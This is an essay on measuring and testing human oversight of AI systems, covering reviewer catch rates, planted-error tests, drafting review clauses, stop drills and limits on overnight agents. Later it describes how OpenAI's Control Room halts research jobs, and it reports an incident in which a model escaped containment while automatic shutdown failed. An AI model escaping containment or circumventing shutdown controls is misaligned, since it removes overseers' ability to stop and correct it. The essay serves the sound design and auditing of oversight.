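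Other AI models can also provide information to help reviewers judge a system's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice.

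Explanations from the same system help less reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by more in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But if an explanation makes people follow the AI's advice more often, it helps when the advice is right and does harm when the advice is wrong, which is when overseers need help.

Reviewers need more time when the system's output is harder to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI helped in mammography but not with difficult written cases, though nobody has tested the idea directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify.

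The *base rate of errors* also affects how well reviewers pay attention. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that people miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rarer. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. Even if software removed half the mammograms without removing any cancers, the rate among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. Since reliable systems also make reviewers careless, a better system may lower *d* as well as *e*.

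Reviewers also need feedback, which many never get. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. But feedback may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

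Skills can also fade without practice. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found them in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

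Some failures are invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. An analyst can calculate these error rates from the hospital's records, but a doctor can't infer them from an occasional false alert.

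*Incentives* determine whether reviewers use their abilities. Several of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. This is often sensible for the user, who saves time, but less so for an applicant whose application looks routine to the recruiter. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions. This could increase *f* as well as *d* if reviewers overturn correct outputs to show diligence.

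### False assurance, or protection of another kind?

The legal debate began before most of these experiments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they assumed, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms. Green argued that the policies fail and also create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets both agencies and vendors avoid blame. He proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they rely on works.

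The later experiments partly support Green's first claim. People do catch errors, but usually too few to make a bad system safe. Laboratory experiments cannot test his second claim, which is about what governments do with the assurance that human review provides. Wilson and colleagues extend the argument to companies and recommend asking, for every "human in the loop", what effect the person has and whether any research demonstrates it.

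One reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with equal treatment. On this view, a person who loses a job is entitled to have somebody listen and give reasons, even if the software makes mistakes less often than managers do.

An appeal can also improve accuracy, because it directs the reviewer to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are mistakes. Half of the people wrongly refused appeal, but only 5% of those correctly refused do. The reviewer reads about 73 files, about a third of which contain a mistake. If the reviewer again corrects 40% of the mistakes (*d*) and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct refusals (*f*), they correct ten mistakes and add one. If they read all 1,000 files, they would correct 20 mistakes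 and add 19.

The real advantage is probably larger, since an applicant can supply facts that the software didn't have. But 25 of the people wrongly refused never appeal, so no reviewer sees their files.

Review may also ensure that a named person is responsible for each decision. This is a good reason for review only if that person has real authority over the outcome. A clerk with 48 seconds per case can offer neither a hearing nor an explanation, and naming that clerk as responsible mostly protects the managers who set the pace. Dignity and responsibility therefore justify fewer, slower reviews by people who can change the result. Any claim to the public that the reviewer makes the system accurate still needs to be backed by measurement, because these reasons don't support it.

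## How an oversight duty can be written and checked

An inspector can measure human review only if the duty is worded in measurable terms. Loring and Baptista (2026) begin *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* with a sentence they find in many company policies, risk assessments and contracts: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." A bank clerk who confirms 600 refusals a day without opening a file complies with that requirement.

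The lawyers Loring and Baptista distinguish between the control a company states, the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it operated. At the bank, the policy sentence is the stated control, and the mechanism is the clerk's screen, time, training and authority. The evidence is whatever record the bank can later produce, but a log of 600 clicks on "confirm" doesn't prove that the control operated.

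### Rewriting the sentence

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating human oversight as a separate category of requirement, as engineers already treat safety and privacy. Software engineers judge written requirements by the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, whose criteria include completeness, feasibility and verifiability. The phrase "subject to human review" is incomplete because it omits who reviews and when, and an inspector can hardly verify it because almost any human involvement would satisfy it.

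A better version for the bank is "A payments reviewer shall approve each proposed refusal before it takes effect." This says who must act, on which cases and when. But the clerk with 600 cases would still comply with it, so the clause must specify more. The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

| Question | Wording of the clause | What an inspector asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One named reviewer, who has passed the error test in the past six months, approves each proposed refusal before it takes effect. | Rosters, test results, and the reviewers' targets and bonus scheme |
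| What do they see? | The reviewer sees the payment, the customer's payments over the past year, the reasons for the score and the software's known weaknesses. | A past case, reopened exactly as the reviewer saw it |
| How long do they have? | The bank assigns no reviewer more than 100 refusals a day. | Times at which reviewers opened and closed each case, and staff hours |
| What may they change? | The reviewer may release the payment or call the customer without asking permission. | Permission settings, and a list of releases that managers reversed |
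| How fast can they stop the system? | Any reviewer can halt all refusals within 60 seconds. Pending payments then wait for manual review. | Results of unannounced drills |
| What does the bank record? | The bank records the score, software version, information shown, reviewer, times, decision and reason. | Review records for 20 refusals that the inspector picks from the payment ledger |
| What follows a failure? | If reviewers fail the error test or a drill fails, a named manager suspends the software within one working day. | Dates of failures, suspensions and retests |

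The inspector picks refusals from the ledger because the ledger would include any that bypassed the reviewers. The review log contains only cases that somebody reviewed.

Naming one reviewer for each case prevents two people from relying on each other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring example with two designated overseers. The last row addresses a problem that Loring and Baptista describe, in which staff report a fault to someone without the authority to suspend the system.

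A statute that covers both banks and hospitals cannot set these numbers, but it could require each firm to set its own and hold the firm to them. Firms would be tempted to choose numbers that are easy to meet, so inspectors would also need to test whether the resulting review works.

### Checking documents and testing people

Buscemi and colleagues break the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 broad requirements, 48 narrower ones and 66 verification activities. The seven activities for human oversight are all controls, which examine procedures, rather than tests of performance. Four of the seven concern the overseer's work. For each of these four, the table includes a possible test that is not part of the published mapping.

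| Control in the mapping | Documents that support it | Test that could accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| *Manual override*: an operator can take control at any time | User manual, permission settings | A timed attempt to take control at an unannounced moment |
| *Supervisory control*: operators can supervise and step in | Job descriptions, training records | The share of planted errors that operators catch |
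| *Strategic governance*: the organisation has defined and documented its oversight | Policies, list of responsible staff | A staged alarm, followed until it reaches someone who can suspend the system |
| *Audit trails*: tamper-evident logs record the system's actions | Description of the logging system | An attempt to alter an entry without leaving a trace |

Buscemi and colleagues tried their mapping on software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The software was tested with crafted attacks and simulated heavy traffic. On human oversight, the case study records that engineers can override the software's decisions and that they verify its output before it is used in final decisions, but it does not measure how many of the software's mistakes they notice.

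One of the mapping's robustness tests is "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic setting to see whether a system copes. Such a measurement would apply the same idea to a reviewer, by planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the results are not clear enough. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The clerk with 600 cases may have a cancel button, a training certificate and a written warning about automation bias. That would satisfy every item on the checklist, so nobody would run the experiment. Where mistakes can seriously harm people, the experiment should be run whatever the checklist shows.

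Management standards help ensure that a firm repeats its checks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers tasks such as assigning responsibilities, keeping logs and improving procedures over time. Buscemi and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. A bank could follow the standard and still have clerks who miss most errors.

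Standards bodies have also been working on human oversight. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42105 was a committee draft, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a "trustworthiness framework". *How to Test for Compliance* warns that unless such standards set concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a firm is allowed to justify it afterwards.

### The workload test

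The clerk has 48 seconds per case if they work eight hours without a break, or 42 seconds if they take an hour of breaks. An inspector can calculate both figures from the case log and the roster.

The inspector can't conclude much from this result without knowing how long a proper review takes. Suppose reviewers who read the customer's history and sometimes make a phone call need an average of four minutes per case. 600 cases then take 40 hours. A reviewer who has seven hours for reviews can handle 105 cases, so the bank needs six reviewers, and the draft clause's limit of 100 cases is about right.

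The workload test can prove that proper review was impossible, but not that it took place. A clerk can leave a file open while doing something else, and an experienced reviewer may rightly confirm an obvious fraud in ten seconds.

### The planted-error test

A *planted-error test* measures how many errors a reviewer catches by mixing known errors in with real cases. The bank could take past payments that proved genuine, change the names, and put them in the queue marked as probable fraud. The reviewer catches the error by releasing the payment, and no real money moves.

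If a reviewer catches a share *d* of such errors, and the result of one case does not affect the next, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors is *dⁿ*. A reviewer who catches 80% has a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching 14 out of 14, and a worse reviewer has a smaller chance. A perfect score on 14 cases therefore shows a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Thirteen cases would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

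For any other rate, the required number *n* is the smallest whole number that satisfies *dⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which is ln 0.05 / ln *d* rounded up.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses none | Chance of a perfect score at exactly that rate | Planted errors needed if the test allows one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 4.4% | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% | 93 |

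A single miss weakens the result considerably. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 15.4% chance of missing exactly one of 14 and an almost 20% chance of missing at most one. Catching 13 of 14 shows only that the true rate is at least about 70%.

The bank has to decide before the test whether a reviewer can miss one error and still pass. For example, it could plant 14 errors and, if the reviewer misses just one, add eight more and require the reviewer to catch all eight. Under that rule, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 7% chance of passing.

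Short tests also fail many good reviewers. Someone who catches 90% of errors will catch 14 out of 14 only 23% of the time. With 59 planted errors, a reviewer can miss six and still demonstrate a catch rate of 80%, and the reviewer who catches 90% will pass 62% of the time. The bank could also pool a whole team's results, which would measure its review process without ranking individuals on a handful of cases.

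A reviewer who releases every payment would catch every planted error, so the test must also include known frauds. By the same arithmetic, if the reviewer refuses all 59 known frauds, the bank can be 95% confident that they release no more than 5% of frauds.

These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. A reviewer who catches a misspelt name may still miss a pattern of refusals against one nationality. Planted errors should also be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. Fourteen among 1,000 real cases would barely change the queue. Some failures are hard to plant because experts disagree about which outcome would have been fair.

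### Why the override rate misleads

A bank might prefer to report how often its reviewers overrule the software, since this costs almost nothing to calculate. In the notation of the error formula, where *e* is the software's error rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, the override rate is

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

One number is not enough to work out three unknown ones. At each of the three banks in the table, reviewers release ten of 1,000 payments that the software proposed to refuse.

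| Bank | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals the reviewer catches | Frauds the reviewer releases | Override rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 90 |
| Good software, reviewer who guesses badly | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 10 |

A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by releasing payments at random. But an inspector can still use the rate to decide where to look. If it falls by half after a software update, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. Planted errors can measure the reviewers' attention, and an independent second review of a random sample of refusals can estimate how many errors remain.

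### Timing a stop

The draft clause lets any reviewer halt refusals within 60 seconds. A drill can test this, but the result depends on when timing starts.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, including the training and evaluation of models, within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys an AI control room") explains the mechanism:

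1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped.
2. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

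The 35 seconds leave out the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In the incident behind OpenAI's September pause, an alert came within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later. If a working 35-second stop had been triggered when the human acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended in less than 19 minutes.

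Even without a technical failure, people may need much longer than the machine. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds come after an hour. The monitoring system can also pause a job directly, without waiting for staff.

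A drill that tests human oversight should begin with a staged problem instead of an order to stop. Sterz and colleagues read the AI Act's provisions on overriding and stopping a system as requiring both causal power and self-control. If a manager tells an engineer to press the button, the drill tests only the engineer's causal power to stop the system. An inspector should record when the problem began, when the alarm came, when someone decided to act and when the system's last action took effect. The last time matters because blocking a model's output does not recall an email it has already sent, and may not end a program it has already started.

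One successful drill proves little about reliability. By the arithmetic used for planted errors, 59 successful drills in a row would show that the stop works at least 95% of the time. Software can run most of these drills automatically, but some need to include the people on duty, preferably at night or during lunch.

### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent can change outside systems before a person reviews the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing policies often do not directly address who may authorise, monitor and stop such actions.

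Suppose a hotel chain's agent processes suppliers' invoices overnight and takes 2,000 steps in nine hours. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need nearly 17 hours. Approving only the goal, "pay this month's invoices", would leave the agent almost entirely free to decide how to do it. Loring and Baptista point out that a person who approves an objective may not have approved the data the agent consults, the tools it uses or the transactions it makes.

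A workable clause would require a person to approve consequential steps. For this agent, these might be payments above €500, changes to a supplier's bank details, and messages to new recipients outside the company. The payment and email systems should enforce the rule, because the agent could misjudge which steps are consequential.

A threshold for single payments would still let the agent make 20 payments of €490 and spend €9,800 without asking anyone. A *spending limit* of €5,000 a night would stop it after ten. The agent should also have its own account, with permissions that expire in the morning and that it cannot extend. If it used an employee's account, the log would not show whether the agent or the employee had acted.

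The hotel can require fewer approvals by making actions reversible. If payments wait until 10 a.m., an accountant can cancel them after arriving at work. Deleted files can stay in a recovery folder for 30 days. Nobody can reliably recall confidential data sent to an outsider, so a person should approve any message containing such data before it is sent.

An inspector can test all of this on a copy of the system. The inspector could submit an invoice with an altered bank account number and see whether the agent requests approval and whether the accountant notices the change. The inspector could also stop the agent just after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment. If the agent pays the invoice again when it restarts, the stop did not leave the system in a safe state.

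But if the agent asks for approval 300 times a day, the accountant will soon be in the same position as the bank clerk. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that such systems might need limits set before deployment. Software can also monitor every step. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The monitoring software can make mistakes too, so it also needs to be tested with planted errors.

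### Cost, gaming and blame

At four minutes per case, testing one reviewer on 59 planted errors and 59 known frauds takes almost eight hours. Preparing realistic cases takes more work. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that experiments require expertise in fields such as psychology, that their results may not transfer to other settings, and that firms may need to repeat them after updates or staff changes. Such testing would be hardest for small firms. A software provider could prepare cases for all its customers, but it would have an incentive to choose errors that reviewers easily catch, so a public authority would be a better keeper of the test cases.

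The larger expense is review itself, since the bank in the example needs six reviewers instead of one. That is not really a cost of testing, because the bank had promised human review without paying for enough of it.

Firms can also game the tests by warning staff, planting obvious errors or reporting only the best scores. If each of 20 reviewers has an 80% chance of catching each error, there is a 59% chance that at least one will catch 14 out of 14. Inspectors should therefore choose the cases and dates themselves and see every result. They can also compare how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch real errors found by a second review. Reviewers who catch nearly all the planted errors but few of the real ones have probably learned to recognise the test.

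Test results could also make it easier to blame reviewers for an organisation's failures. A manager who allowed 48 seconds per case could dismiss a clerk for scoring nine out of 14. The workload record gives the clerk some protection, because it shows how much time the manager allowed. The clause should also require the bank to examine workload, screen design and training before it considers disciplining a reviewer who fails a test.

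Ben Green's alternative would require the organisation that controls the software, the staff and the data to prove that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Under most current rules, a bank can start using the software without that proof, and an inspector or a customer has to discover that the review doesn't work.

Reviewers are most alert when a system is new, so a test before deployment is not enough. Those who pass a trial in March may have stopped reading the files by September, after months in which the software has nearly always been right. The bank should therefore have to pass a test before launch and keep planting errors afterwards.

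The standard of proof should also depend partly on what the software replaces. If the bank's clerks wrongly refuse more payments without the software than with it, blocking the software because its reviewers miss some errors would leave customers worse off. If the reviewers fail the test, the bank could give them fewer cases or better information and test them again. If they still fail, the bank should have to justify the software by its measured accuracy alone, without counting the reviewers as a safeguard.
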